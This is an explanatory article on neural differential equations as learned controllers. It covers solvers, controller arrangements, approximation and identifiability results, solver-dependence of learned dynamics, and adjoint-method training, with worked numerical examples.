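# Neural differential equations as learned controllers: what they offer and why their learned dynamics are hard to understand

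## What a neural differential equation is and how it can control something

A neural differential equation is a differential equation in which a trained neural network takes the place of a formula from physics, chemistry or biology. Differential equations are usually used to describe continuous change, and much of control engineering relies on them, so researchers have tried using neural differential equations to control simulated reactors, cars, drones and robot arms. Training determines what the network contributes, which makes the equation adaptable but also means that nobody specified what its terms represent.

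### From a cooling cup to a learned equation

A cup of tea at 80 °C stands in a room at 20 °C. The tea loses heat in proportion to the difference between the two temperatures:

dT/dt = −k (T − 20)

Here T is the temperature of the tea, t is time in minutes and k is a constant that depends on the cup. With k = 0.1 per minute, tea at 80 °C cools at 6 degrees per minute, and tea at 30 °C cools at 1 degree per minute. The equation is an ordinary differential equation (ODE). It gives the rate of change at every temperature, so the starting temperature determines all later ones.

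A solver is a routine that computes those later values, and the resulting curve is called a trajectory. Euler's method, the simplest solver, multiplies the present rate by a short time step and adds the result to the present value. A one-minute step takes the tea from 80 to 80 + 1 × (−6) = 74 °C. At 74 °C the rate is −5.4, so the next step ends at 68.6 °C. The exact values are 74.3 and 69.1 °C. Euler's method gives temperatures that are too low because it holds the rate constant for the whole minute, while the real tea cools more slowly as its temperature drops. Two half-minute steps end the first minute at 74.15 °C, which is closer. Adaptive solvers estimate this error and adjust the step length to keep it within a set tolerance.

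One number describes the tea, but a pendulum needs two, its angle and its angular velocity, because a pendulum passing its lowest point may be swinging left or right. A system's state is the list of numbers that, together with any outside inputs, determines how the system evolves. The function on the right-hand side of the equation is called the vector field. For the pendulum, it can be drawn as a plane with angle on one axis and angular velocity on the other, where an arrow at each point shows the direction and speed at which the state moves. A trajectory is the path the state takes as it follows these arrows.

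In a neural ODE a neural network supplies the arrows:

dx/dt = f(x, t; θ)

Here x is the state and θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The solver works as before. For example, with a single state variable, a one-unit network could be f(x; θ) = −2 tanh(0.5x), where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and θ consists of −2 and 0.5. At x = 1 the rate is −0.92. An Euler step of 0.1 multiplies this rate by 0.1 and adds the result to x, giving x = 0.908. A practical network has many more units and parameters, but the solver computes the step in the same way.

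Kidger (2022), in *On Neural Differential Equations*, a doctoral thesis that surveys the field, points out that fitting a differential equation to data is ordinary practice. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak with a differential equation for the susceptible, infected and removed shares of a population, and they can fit its two constants by comparing the model's trajectories with case data. A neural ODE can be fitted the same way, with a more flexible right-hand side. It is harder to interpret, because a single weight in a network usually has no meaning of its own, whereas one of the epidemiologist's constants is the infectivity of the disease. Kidger also warns that neural differential equations are often confused with physics-informed neural networks. In a neural differential equation the network specifies the equation, whereas a physics-informed neural network approximates the solution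 of an equation that is already specified.

Researchers were using neural networks as differential equations before the term "neural differential equation" was in use. In the early 1990s, researchers trained a network to match the dynamics of a chemical reaction, and others were already controlling robots with continuous-time recurrent neural networks (CT-RNNs), in which a differential equation couples simple units with fixed time constants. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a 1992 network by Beer and Gallagher whose dynamics compensated for a change in the robot's body. The current work began with *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018), which started from the residual network, a standard design in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Each layer then has the form of an Euler step of length one. As the steps shrink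 and layers are added, the network approaches an ordinary differential equation (ODE). Chen and colleagues solved that ODE with an off-the-shelf solver and showed how to train the network without storing the solver's intermediate results. They have since corrected an efficiency figure that was too low because of a bug in the experiment's logging. The backward pass of training needed about 0.8 times as many evaluations of the network as the forward pass, rather than the roughly half reported in earlier versions.

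### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers use the word "plant" for the system they want to control, such as a reactor, a car or a simulation. The controller, or policy, is the rule that turns observations or states into control inputs such as a force, a steering angle or a dose. With an input u, the plant's equation becomes dx/dt = f(x, u).

Böttcher (2025), in *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks*, uses a small example that shows the parts. A block slides against friction, with position x and velocity v:

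dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −v + u

The block starts at position 0 with velocity 1, and after one unit of time it should be at position 1, again with velocity 1, using as little work as possible. The best force is a constant u = 1, which exactly cancels the friction. An Euler step of 0.1 then moves the block from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), and ten steps bring it to the target. Böttcher had a network with eight hidden layers of six units choose the force as a function of time, and trained it only on the distance between the final state and the target. The learned force closely resembled the constant optimum.

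This controller is open-loop, meaning that it follows a schedule regardless of where the block is. Suppose a knock at half-time slows the block to a velocity of 0.8. The scheduled force stays at 1, and the block ends at position 0.92 with velocity 0.88. A controller that receives the state as its input can push harder after the knock. Plant and controller then form a closed loop, in which the controller's output changes the state and the state changes the controller's next output. This feedback accounts for most of control's usefulness and much of the difficulty of analysing it. A slightly wrong command leads to a slightly different state, which may be one that did not occur in the controller's training.

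### Four arrangements that share the name

Papers on neural ODEs and control use the same words for quite different constructions. The constructions differ in what the network represents, what the designer knows beforehand, and whether the equation runs in the controlled system's time or the network's own internal time.

The most direct construction puts a policy network inside plant equations that the designer already has. If the policy is u = π(x; θ), substituting it into the plant's equation gives

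dx/dt = f(x, π(x; θ))

and the whole closed loop is a neural ODE, although only part of its right-hand side is a network. Sandoval, Petsagkourakis and del Rio-Chanona (2022), in *Neural ODEs as Feedback Policies for Nonlinear Optimal Control*, stress this difference from the 2018 design: the weights define the control function and leave the rest of the system alone. Training simulates the loop from a starting state, adds up a cost along the trajectory and adjusts θ to lower it, often with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by integrating a second differential equation backwards in time. Since the policy gives a command for every state, including states away from the best path, training it redraws the arrows across the whole state space. A fixed schedule of commands cannot do that. Time in the equation is the plant's own time.

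The plant's equations are often unknown. A neural ODE can then serve as a learned model of the plant, dx/dt = g(x, u; γ), where γ stands for the model's parameters. The solver starts from a recorded state and uses the recorded inputs to predict the next state, and training adjusts γ to reduce the difference between the prediction and the next recorded state. A separate procedure, such as a planner or a reinforcement-learning algorithm, tries out actions on the model and picks those that give good results. *DyNODE* (2020) justified using a solver on the grounds that differential equations govern the underlying states, so predicting them is a numerical integration task. *Neural ODE and SDE Models for Adaptation and Planning* (2026) extends the approach to inherently random plants by adding a noise term, which makes the ODE a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Time in the equation still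 represents the plant's time, but it is now simulated, and an action that succeeds in simulation can fail on the real plant wherever the model is wrong.

*Neural Control* (2024) nests these constructions by training a controller network h inside a plant network g, which gives dx/dt = g(x, h(x, t; θ), t; γ). This has the same form as the closed loop with known equations, but both the plant model and the controller are learned, so a good simulated result depends on both networks.

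A controller may also have continuous dynamics of its own. In a CT-RNN each unit i has an activation y_i, and the equation for it is

τ_i dy_i/dt = −y_i + Σ_j w_ji σ(y_j + b_j) + I_i

where τ_i is a time constant, w_ji the weight of the connection from unit j, b_j a bias, σ an S-shaped function and I_i an input from outside. Without the last two terms this is the cooling cup again: the activation decays towards zero, quickly if τ_i is small and slowly if it is large. The connections and the sensors keep moving the level towards which the activation decays. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) uses ten such units to drive a simulated robot. Two units receive the signals of the left and right sensors, and the activations of two others, after rescaling, set the speeds of the left and right motors. In a liquid time-constant network (LTC),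 a later relative, the time constant of each unit varies with its input and state.

The activations form a hidden state, separate from the plant's state, that gives the controller a memory, so the same sensor reading can lead to different commands depending on what came before. Any analysis of the closed loop must therefore track the robot and the ten activations together. The designer chooses the form of the controller's equation but doesn't need to know the plant's equations, because the parameters can be learned from recorded examples or by trial and error on the plant or a simulator. Training can be difficult. *Neuroevolving Electronic Dynamical Networks* (2024) lists unstable behaviour and slow convergence among the problems that the complex dynamics of such networks can cause.

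The last construction uses an ODE to produce each action. It developed from the continuous normalizing flow, which Chen and colleagues described. That method starts from random numbers and integrates a neural ODE to turn them into a plausible sample of the data. If the data are robot actions, the result is a command for the robot. Researchers now commonly train such equations for robot policies by flow matching. The state in the equation is then an unfinished action, for instance a list of joint movements that begins as noise. The time variable usually runs from 0 to 1 and does not correspond to physical time, and the integration restarts for each new action or short run of actions. A smooth path from noise to command therefore does not imply that the robot's arm will move smoothly.

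| Arrangement | What training determines | What the designer supplies | Time in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy inside known plant equations | The control function | The plant's equations and a cost | The plant's time |
| Learned model of the plant | The plant's vector field, or part of it | Recorded states and inputs, and a planning or learning procedure | The plant's time, in rehearsal |
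| Controller with a continuous hidden state | Weights, biases and time constants of the units | The form of the unit equation, and examples or a reward | The controller's time, alongside the plant's |
| ODE that generates each action | The flow from noise to action | Example actions with the matching observations | An artificial interval, restarted each time |

The same technical word can mean different things in these rows. In the first row, a proof that trajectories settle is about the machine's behaviour. For a controller with a hidden state, a proof about the network alone covers only its activations, so the machine might still oscillate.

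### Claims for the continuous form

The advantage that the literature mentions most often is the ability to handle observations that arrive at irregular times. A conventional recurrent network advances by one step per observation, however much time has passed, unless the designer adds the elapsed time as an input. A differential equation solver can integrate over the actual interval, whether it is 30 milliseconds or 50. However, Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026) point out in their survey, *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, that a neural ODE with an external input needs that input at every instant, so somebody must choose a rule to fill the gaps between readings. Another claimed advantage is smooth commands. Kidger explains that if the network's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state, exactly one trajectory leaves each starting state, and that trajectory is differentiable.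 A command read from the trajectory therefore cannot jump, though it can still change very fast. If the policy acts directly on sensor readings, its commands will jump whenever the readings do.

Some of the evidence that the continuous form needs few parameters comes from image recognition rather than control. Chen and colleagues' continuous network matched a residual network on handwritten digits, with 0.42% errors against 0.41%, using 0.22 million parameters instead of 0.60 million. The ten-unit robot controller has only about a hundred parameters, but an ordinary recurrent network of ten units would have nearly as few, so the low parameter count is mostly due to the designer's choice of a small network. The two kinds of recurrent network are also closely related. Razzaq and colleagues note that an Euler step of length one turns a CT-RNN with unit time constants into the classic discrete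 recurrent network of 1990.

A more specific benefit is that a neural differential equation can borrow methods from control theory, which has long described plants in the same form, dx/dt = f(x, u). *Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies* (2024) uses the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that proves stability if it decreases along every trajectory. It also raises the possibility of identifying the plant and designing the controller in a single framework. The drawback is the amount of computation the solver can require. Razzaq and colleagues report that an adaptive solver may evaluate the network a few times on a smooth trajectory and hundreds or thousands of times on a stiff one, where very fast and very slow changes occur together. That variation is too large for a controller that must issue a command every few milliseconds, so its designer may have to fix the number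 of steps and accept a larger numerical error.

### Three senses of understanding a controller

Understanding a controller can mean predicting its behaviour in new states, explaining the mechanism behind that behaviour, or proving that the controller has a certain property. Being able to do one of these does not guarantee being able to do the others.

Anyone with the weights and a correct model of the plant can predict how the controlled system will behave from a new state by running the solver from there. For two state variables, a drawing of the vector field covers all the cases of interest, and Sandoval and colleagues compute such drawings for their controlled systems. Ten values for each of two variables make a hundred starting states, but the method becomes impractical with more variables. A drone modelled as a rigid body has twelve, and the same grid would need a trillion starting states.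 A simulation also reproduces every error in the plant model, so if that model is learned, the simulation predicts the model's behaviour and only indirectly the machine's.

Explaining a mechanism means saying which parts of the network produce a behaviour and how changing those parts would change it. Sandoval and colleagues call the relation between their policy's parameters and the resulting commands a black box. An untrained policy could drive the plant into forbidden states, and because of this opacity they could not pick better starting weights by hand. They instead trained the network first to imitate a reasonable sequence of commands, then on the real objective. Including known physics in the equation gives only limited help. Kidger describes models that add a network to a textbook equation and warns that the textbook constants may lose their usual meaning, because the network can model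 part of the behaviour that the constants are supposed to describe. Fitting the textbook part first, or penalising a large network term, reduces the problem.

*Neural Distributed Controllers with Port-Hamiltonian Structures* (2024) builds controllers from equations that track stored energy. This makes the closed loop stable, in the sense that a disturbance of finite energy causes a response of finite energy. The guarantee holds for any weights, before or after training, provided that the designer sets one constant correctly. Because it doesn't depend on the weights, it doesn't show what the network has learned or whether it does its job well.

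A few terms from dynamical systems theory are useful for all three purposes. A fixed point is a state where the vector field is zero, so the system stays there, like the tea at room temperature or a pendulum hanging straight down. The basin of attraction of a fixed point, or of any other stable behaviour, is the set of starting states that lead to it. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the vector field, and it describes how the system behaves near a given state. For the tea it is the single number −0.1, and the minus sign means that small departures from room temperature shrink.

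As early as 1995, Beer argued in *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* that the growing use of these networks as model nervous systems for autonomous agents called for a comprehensive understanding of their dynamics. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* analyzed the dynamics of a complete simulated agent, whose small neural network had been evolved by a genetic algorithm to catch circular objects and avoid diamond-shaped ones. The algorithm selected networks for this behavior, so researchers still had to work out how the evolved network told the shapes apart.

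## Mathematical results: what these equations can represent and why the learned one is not unique

Training can only find behaviour that the equation can produce. With enough units, neural differential equations can approximate almost any smooth system for a limited time. The same flexibility makes a trained equation hard to interpret, because many different equations fit the same data.

### What a large network can approximate

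The basic theorem concerns CT-RNNs and goes back to *Approximation of dynamical systems by continuous time recurrent neural networks* (Nakamura and Funahashi, 1993). *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems* (Funahashi and Nakamura) states that a CT-RNN with n output units, some hidden units and a suitable starting state can approximate any finite-time trajectory of a given system with n state variables.

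Their proof embeds the system in a larger one, and a short calculation shows how this can work. An ordinary layered network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so some choice of weights A and B and biases c brings the equation

dx/dt = −x/τ + A σ(Bx + c)

as close as desired to the system's true law. This is not yet a CT-RNN, because σ acts on mixtures of the state variables, whereas in a CT-RNN it acts on the activation of one unit at a time. The remedy is to add one hidden unit for each mixture, h = Bx + c. Differentiating h gives

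dh/dt = −(h − c)/τ + BA σ(h)

and x and h together now satisfy the CT-RNN equation, with c as a constant input. The hidden units must start at Bx + c, which explains the condition on the starting state. A proof published in 2000 extended the theorem to systems with an external input, which every controlled plant has.

The theorem does not specify how many hidden units are needed or how to train them. It also holds only over a finite time, which matters for a controller that has to run for hours. A frictionless pendulum and one with very slight friction swing almost identically for a minute, but only the one with friction eventually stops. Small errors in a vector field can grow exponentially along a trajectory, so a good match over ten seconds guarantees little about the next thousand. Mathematicians have proved approximation results for unlimited time, but only for restricted classes of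 systems, such as those in which the influence of the past gradually fades.

Razzaq and colleagues rank LTCs between CT-RNNs and general neural ODEs in expressiveness. Since a CT-RNN of unlimited size can approximate any smooth system for a finite time, the ranking can matter only for networks of limited size or for exact representation.

### Trajectories that cannot cross

In an autonomous equation, dx/dt = f(x), the rate of change depends only on the state, not on time. Two trajectories that reached the same state would have to continue together, so they cannot cross. On a line, a point travelling from −1 to +1 would have to meet one travelling from +1 to −1. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, proved that no neural ODE with a single state variable can make this swap. When they trained one to do it, the network sent every starting point to 0, which gives the smallest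 squared error available. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) gives the same result for the reflection that sends every x to −x.

A second coordinate removes the obstacle. Let a start at 0 and use the equations

dx/dt = −πa,  da/dt = πx

The point (x, a) makes half a turn in one unit of time, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) swap places. Halfway through, both points have x = 0, but one has a = 1 and the other a = −1, so they never meet. Dupont and colleagues call this augmentation. They append zeros to each input and let the equation use the extra coordinates.

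Dupont and colleagues also tested a case in two dimensions. The network had to map points in a disc to −1 and points in a ring around it to +1, with only a linear function applied after the ODE. An ODE can stretch and bend the plane but cannot tear it, so the disc cannot leave the ring. The plain neural ODE still learned an approximation, because the training set contained separate points and the flow could squeeze the disc through the gaps between them. This solution generalised badly. When they removed slices of the plane from the training data, the plain model had a large validation error and the augmented model had almost none. Augmentation also helped on images with the same number of parameters, raising test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on handwritten digits and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

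*Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) points out that the paths of a time-varying equation can cross in two or more dimensions, though not on a line, provided that the two points pass the crossing at different times.

The restriction is less serious for control than it first appears. It applies to the map from the start of an ODE to its end, so it does not limit a policy u = π(x) that computes a command directly from the state. Nor does it hinder a learned plant model that receives the complete state, because an autonomous plant's own trajectories do not cross. The restriction becomes a problem when part of the state is missing. For example, no first-order autonomous equation in a pendulum's angle alone can describe its swing. The model also needs the angular velocity, or a hidden variable that can replace it.

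### Guarantees for finite data

Álvarez-López, Liverani and Zuazua (2026), in *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs*, study a common design in which time is an additional input:

dx/dt = Σ_i w_i max(a_i · x + b_i t + c_i, 0)

Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, and the term b_i t moves that boundary at constant speed. Given N training pairs in two or more dimensions, with all inputs different and all targets different, 2N units are enough to carry every input exactly to its target, and the proof constructs the weights explicitly.

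An equation that reaches N targets may still behave badly between the training points. Álvarez-López and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, that the flow can carry whole separate regions into arbitrarily small balls around chosen targets. A network with this property can imitate a nearest-neighbour predictor, which gives each new point the value of the closest training example. Its expected squared error then falls with the number of examples at least as fast as

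(log N / N)^(2α/d)

up to a constant factor. Here d is the number of state variables, and α, between 0 and 1, measures the smoothness of the target function. With α = 1, and ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes twice as many examples in two dimensions. For the twelve state variables of a drone it takes 64 times as many.

These rates rest on strong assumptions. The training targets contain no noise, the inputs are independent samples that cover a whole box, and the test points come from the same distribution. Robot recordings usually violate the first two conditions, since sensors are noisy and each state depends on the one before. The required number of units may also grow faster than any polynomial in N. The theorem only establishes that suitable weights exist, so training might not find them. In the experiments, trained networks needed far fewer units than the theory requires.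 With eight variables and 5,000 examples of a smooth function, a network with 51 units and 926 parameters reached a mean squared test error of 0.043, compared with 0.090 for the nearest-neighbour predictor, which stores 80,000 numbers. But both target functions were simple formulas, and the test points came from the same box as the training points.

Álvarez-López and colleagues also show why the time input matters. Without it, a region cannot pass through the space that another region occupies, although isolated points can go around each other. They trained networks with and without the time input, at matched parameter counts, to send the two colours of a checkerboard to opposite corners. The gap in test error between the two kinds of network grew as the board went from two squares per side to four.

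### States the data never reached

An existence theorem shows that at least one suitable equation exists. Learning about a plant from its trained model requires identifiability, which means that the data rule out all other equations. Neural ODEs often lack this property.

Suppose that the true law is dx/dt = −x and that every recording starts at x = 1. The state decays towards 0 and never becomes negative. A small network could have the form

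f(x) = −max(x, 0) + c max(−x, 0)

For positive x the second term is zero, so f(x) = −x whatever the value of c. Training on these data therefore leaves c at its initial value. If c is 1, the network matches the true law everywhere. If c is −1, a state that starts at −0.1 diverges to minus infinity. The two models have the same training error, and the same test error on any recording that starts at x = 1.

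Recordings leave more of the state space unvisited as the number of state variables grows, because each recording traces a single curve through it. A controller that uses the model can steer the plant off those curves, and researchers have tested what happens then in experiments with learned plant models.

Gaps between samples leave a further freedom. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, give the example

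dp/dt = 1,  dq/dt = sin(2πp/h + b)

where h is the time between samples. Within each interval q moves away and comes back, so every sample shows the same value of q, and the data cannot reveal b. A model in which q never moves fits equally well. Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that neither the true law nor the learned one varies too rapidly. The assumption is reasonable for a slow reactor, less so for a machine that vibrates.

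Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, found such a difference in a trained network. They simulated a particle sliding with friction through a landscape with three valleys, and trained a neural ODE to predict from the initial position and velocity where the particle would come to rest. The true vector field has an attracting fixed point for each valley. The trained field had none and instead pushed the three groups of points towards different regions, so inspecting it would give the wrong number of resting places. The network's only training target was the final valley, and complete trajectories would have constrained it more.

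### The choice of coordinates

Even unlimited data leave the coordinates of a hidden state open. Suppose that a controller's hidden state follows dx/dt = f(x) and that its command is y = Cx, where C is a matrix. Any invertible matrix T defines new coordinates z = Tx, and in these the controller becomes

dz/dt = T f(T⁻¹z),  y = CT⁻¹z

The transformed controller gives the same commands as the original at every moment. The argument also holds with sensor input, because T transforms the input term in the same way.

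Take two hidden variables that decay independently, one three times as fast as the other, with their sum as the command:

dx₁/dt = −x₁,  dx₂/dt = −3x₂,  y = x₁ + x₂

The sum and the difference, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, describe the same state. Substituting them gives

dz₁/dt = −2z₁ + z₂,  dz₂/dt = z₁ − 2z₂,  y = z₁

The first version looks like a fast unit and a slow unit with no connection between them, and the second looks like two units of equal speed that excite each other. No recording of the commands could distinguish them, so the controller's behaviour does not determine the wiring or the time constants of the individual units.

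Some properties survive the change. Both versions have a single fixed point, at zero, and both Jacobians have eigenvalues −1 and −3, the rates at which disturbances die out. Analyzing fixed points can therefore reveal structure that a list of weights does not show.

How far this freedom extends depends on the architecture. In a general neural ODE, the first and last layers of f can absorb T and its inverse, so the transformed equation is another network of the same size. A CT-RNN applies σ to each unit separately, and most choices of T would break that form, but one can still renumber the units. If σ is an odd function, as tanh is, one can also reverse the sign of a unit together with its bias, its inputs and its connections to other units. Variables with a fixed outside meaning have no such freedom. For example, if a plant model's state consists of measured positions and velocities, the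 measurements determine the coordinates.

### The solver as part of the model

Training never sees the vector field directly. It compares the solver's output with the data, so any error in the solver influences the parameters. Take the law dx/dt = −x again, with samples every 0.5 time units, and train a model dx/dt = λx using one Euler step of 0.5 between samples. Starting from x = 1, the true value at the next sample is e^(−0.5) = 0.607. The Euler step gives 1 + 0.5λ. Training therefore finds

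λ = (e^(−0.5) − 1)/0.5 = −0.787

and the one-step error is zero. The true rate is −1. Euler's method overshoots, as it did with the cooling tea, and training has compensated by making the rate smaller. A more accurate solver removes the overshoot but leaves the compensation in place:

| Solver applied to the learned rate −0.787 | x at time 0.5 | x at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, step 0.5 (as in training) | 0.607 | 0.135 |
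| Euler, step 0.25 | 0.645 | 0.173 |
| Euler, step 0.1 | 0.664 | 0.194 |
| Accurate solver | 0.675 | 0.207 |
| True law, for comparison | 0.607 | 0.135 |

Better numerical work makes the prediction worse. At time 2 the accurate solver's value is about 50% too high.

*Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2020) introduced a general description of this effect, which Zhu and colleagues developed further. For a given true law and solver, they look for the altered equation whose numerical solution equals the exact solution of the true one. For Euler's method the altered vector field begins

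f + (h/2) f′f + ...

where h is the step and f′ is the Jacobian. In the example this first correction changes the rate from −1 to −0.75, the next gives −0.792, and further terms approach −0.787. Zhu and colleagues proved that training approximates the altered equation. If the solver has order p (1 for Euler's method, 2 for the midpoint rule), the learned field differs from the true one by at most a constant times h^p, plus a multiple of the remaining prediction error. They checked this on a simulated pendulum and measured exponents of 1.01 for Euler's method and 1.97 for the midpoint rule, so halving the step roughly halves the first error and quarters the second.

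The solver can also add a physical effect to the learned equation that the real system lacks. Euler's method makes a frictionless oscillator gain energy at every step, so an equation that fits the data exactly under Euler's method must contain friction to cancel the gain. For the oscillator dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x with a step of 0.1, the fitted equation has a damping rate of 0.05. Its accurate solution loses about 39% of its amplitude in ten time units, while the true oscillator loses none. An engineer who read the fitted equation as a description of the plant would count on damping that the plant does not have. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for systems that conserve energy, only a symplectic solver, a type designed to preserve the structure of such systems, leads to a learned equation with the same structure. The usual explicit solvers are not symplectic.

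When the solver takes several steps between samples, more than one rate can fit the data exactly. With samples one time unit apart and two Euler steps of 0.5 between them, the rates −0.787 and −3.213 give the same prediction, since (1 − 0.393)² and (1 − 1.607)² are equal. Starting from a positive value, the second model becomes negative halfway between samples and is positive again at the next sample.

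### Experiments on solver dependence

In *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) trained two linear models on this oscillator, sampled every 0.1 time units. Both models could in principle represent the true equation perfectly. One was trained with Euler's method and the other with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which combines four evaluations of the vector field in each step. They then ran each model at many step sizes, with the solver used in its training. The Euler-trained model had a very small error at a step of 0.1 but a much larger one at slightly longer or shorter steps. The error of the RK4-trained model fell as the step shrank and then levelled off.

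They found the same pattern in two pendulum models, a predator–prey model and a simulated fluid flow, using identical networks for both solvers. On the pendulum, they also tried new starting positions with steps a hundred times finer than the training interval, and only the RK4-trained model stayed close to the true trajectories. An ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed the fault, because such data usually have the same spacing as the training data.

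A learned model can fail this test even when it is a readable formula. Krishnapriyan and colleagues repeated the test with SINDy, which fits a short sum of candidate terms to estimated rates of change. The formula failed in the same way when they estimated the rates from the difference between neighbouring samples, which is algebraically the same as an Euler step, but it passed when they used a fourth-order estimate.

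Ott and colleagues trained neural ODE classifiers on two artificial tasks and two image sets with a range of step sizes, then changed the solver or the step for testing. On the three-valley task, training with a step of 1/256 gave smooth trajectories. With a step of 1/8, the computed trajectories crossed, which no true ODE would allow, and accuracy dropped sharply under a more accurate solver. Such a network is a discrete map, although it is written as a differential equation. For each data set they found a critical step size, below which a more accurate solver made no clear difference. Reaching it with Euler's method took between 9 and 16 network evaluations per input for handwritten digits, and between 65 and 129 for a two-dimensional problem of nested circles. These thresholds are probably too lenient for a plant model, because numerical error affects a classification only if it changes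 the class, whereas a controller usually responds to the error itself.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to train with a higher-order solver or a smaller step, which takes more computation. Ott and colleagues automated the choice of step size with an algorithm that pauses at regular intervals during training and compares the accuracy on one batch of data with that of a better solver. If accuracy drops significantly, the algorithm shortens the step; otherwise, it cautiously lengthens it. The resulting accuracy was close to that of a full search over step sizes (95.6% against 96.5% on handwritten digits and 98.9% against 99.2% on the nested circles), although the step kept oscillating around the critical value. *Implementation and (Inverse Modified) Error Analysis for implicitly-templated ODE-nets* (2023) instead uses implicit solvers, which find each new state by solving an equation that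 contains it, and adapts the number of iterations to save computation.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues propose their step-size experiment as a routine check. A model passes if its error settles near the error at the training step as the step size approaches zero. The check takes little computation and applies to any learned vector field, but they tried it only on systems that are neither chaotic nor extremely stiff. A model that passes represents some continuous equation, but that equation may still differ from the plant's. In the decay example, a model with c = −1 would pass on every trajectory that starts at x = 1. Models trained with adaptive solvers also need a check, because Ott and colleagues saw the same change from continuous to discrete behaviour in them, depending on the error tolerance, and the theory of Zhu and colleagues does not yet cover adaptive solvers.

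A designer can also accept the dependence and treat the network, solver and step size as one discrete-time controller. Its behaviour is reproducible as long as nobody changes the solver, but the designer must compute the stability of its fixed points, and any Lyapunov function, for the discrete map. For example, Euler's method with a step size of 1 multiplies the state of dx/dt = −3x by −2 at each step, so the state grows without limit even though the differential equation is stable.

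## Simulated control problems with known equations

When designers know the plant's equations, they need a network only for the policy. They can train it without recorded data because they can simulate the outcome of any policy. For some textbook problems, researchers can also calculate the best possible outcome and measure how close a trained policy comes to it, which is rarely possible on a real machine. If the equations are unknown, designers first have to learn a model of the plant, which adds errors.

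### The cost and the backward equation

The designer first defines a cost J, a single number that is small when the control is good:

J = ∫ ℓ(x, u) dt + φ(x(T))

The running cost ℓ accumulates from time 0 to time T, and φ penalizes the final state. For a hovering drone, ℓ could be the squared distance from its target position. Since the policy u = π(x; θ) supplies the input, J depends only on the starting state and θ. Training computes the gradient dJ/dθ, which measures how J responds to a small change in each parameter, and then moves θ slightly in the direction that lowers J.

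The adjoint method finds this gradient through a sensitivity λ(t), the change in the remaining cost per unit of change in the state at time t. Suppose that something nudges the state slightly. Over a short interval dt the nudge adds ℓ_x dt to the cost per unit of its size, where the subscript stands for the derivative with respect to x. The dynamics meanwhile multiply the nudge by 1 + f_x dt. Therefore

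λ(t) = ℓ_x dt + (1 + f_x dt) λ(t + dt)

and as dt shrinks this becomes a differential equation:

dλ/dt = −f_x λ − ℓ_x,  λ(T) = φ_x

Both derivatives include the policy's own reaction to the nudge. Because the condition on λ applies at the end, the solver runs this equation backwards from T to 0, using the states from the forward simulation. A small change in a parameter pushes on the state at every moment with strength f_θ, and λ converts each push into cost:

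dJ/dθ = ∫ (λ f_θ + ℓ_θ) dt

With several state variables, λ has one component for each. One forward and one backward integration give the derivatives for all parameters, however many there are.

Sandoval and colleagues describe the procedure as a modern variant of control vector iteration, an older method of optimal control. Engineers using that method had to derive the products of λ with the Jacobian by hand. Chen and colleagues compute them with software, which makes the method practical for networks.

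### A worked example

The plant dx/dt = x + u is unstable: without control, x grows by a factor of 2.7 in each unit of time. Let the policy be u = −θx, with a single parameter, and let x start at 1. The cost is the integral of x² over one unit of time. With θ = 2 the closed loop is dx/dt = −x, so the forward simulation gives

x = e^(−t),  J = (1 − e^(−2))/2 = 0.432

For the backward equation, f_x = 1 − θ = −1 and ℓ_x = 2x, which gives

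dλ/dt = λ − 2e^(−t),  λ(1) = 0

The solution is λ = e^(−t) − e^(t−2). It falls from 0.865 at the start to 0 at the end, because a late nudge has little time left in which to add cost. The parameter acts on the state through the term −θx, so f_θ = −x, and it does not appear in the running cost. The gradient is

dJ/dθ = −∫ (e^(−t) − e^(t−2)) e^(−t) dt = −(1 − 3e^(−2))/2 = −0.297

This example is simple enough to check directly. For any θ other than 1,

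J = (1 − e^(−2(θ−1))) / (2(θ−1))

and differentiating at θ = 2 gives e^(−2) − (1 − e^(−2))/2, which is again −0.297. Raising θ by 0.297 would lower J from 0.432 to 0.357. A network policy usually has no such formula for J, so training relies on the numerical gradient.

The gradient in this example is negative for every θ because J does not penalize control effort. J approaches zero as θ grows, so training would keep raising θ until the policy required forces that no motor could deliver. If the running cost is x² + u² instead, then at θ = 2 the cost is 2.16 and the gradient is +0.244, so training lowers θ. It settles at θ = 1, where the control exactly cancels the plant's growth and x stays at 1. If the u² term is weighted by 0.1, the best θ is about 4.3. This weight can therefore determine whether the trained policy returns the state to zero or only stops it from growing.

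### Differentiating through the solver's steps

A solver's run is a long chain of simple calculations, and automatic differentiation can apply the chain rule to it from the last step to the first. This is the same backpropagation that trains ordinary networks, with each time step acting as a layer. In the worked example, an Euler step of length h multiplies x by 1 + h(1 − θ). If the simulated cost is h times the sum of x² at the start of each step, backpropagation gives the following values at θ = 2:

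| Calculation | Cost | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Two Euler steps of 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.250 |
| Ten Euler steps of 0.1 | 0.462 | −0.296 |
| A hundred Euler steps of 0.01 | 0.435 | −0.297 |
| Adjoint equation, solved exactly | 0.432 | −0.297 |

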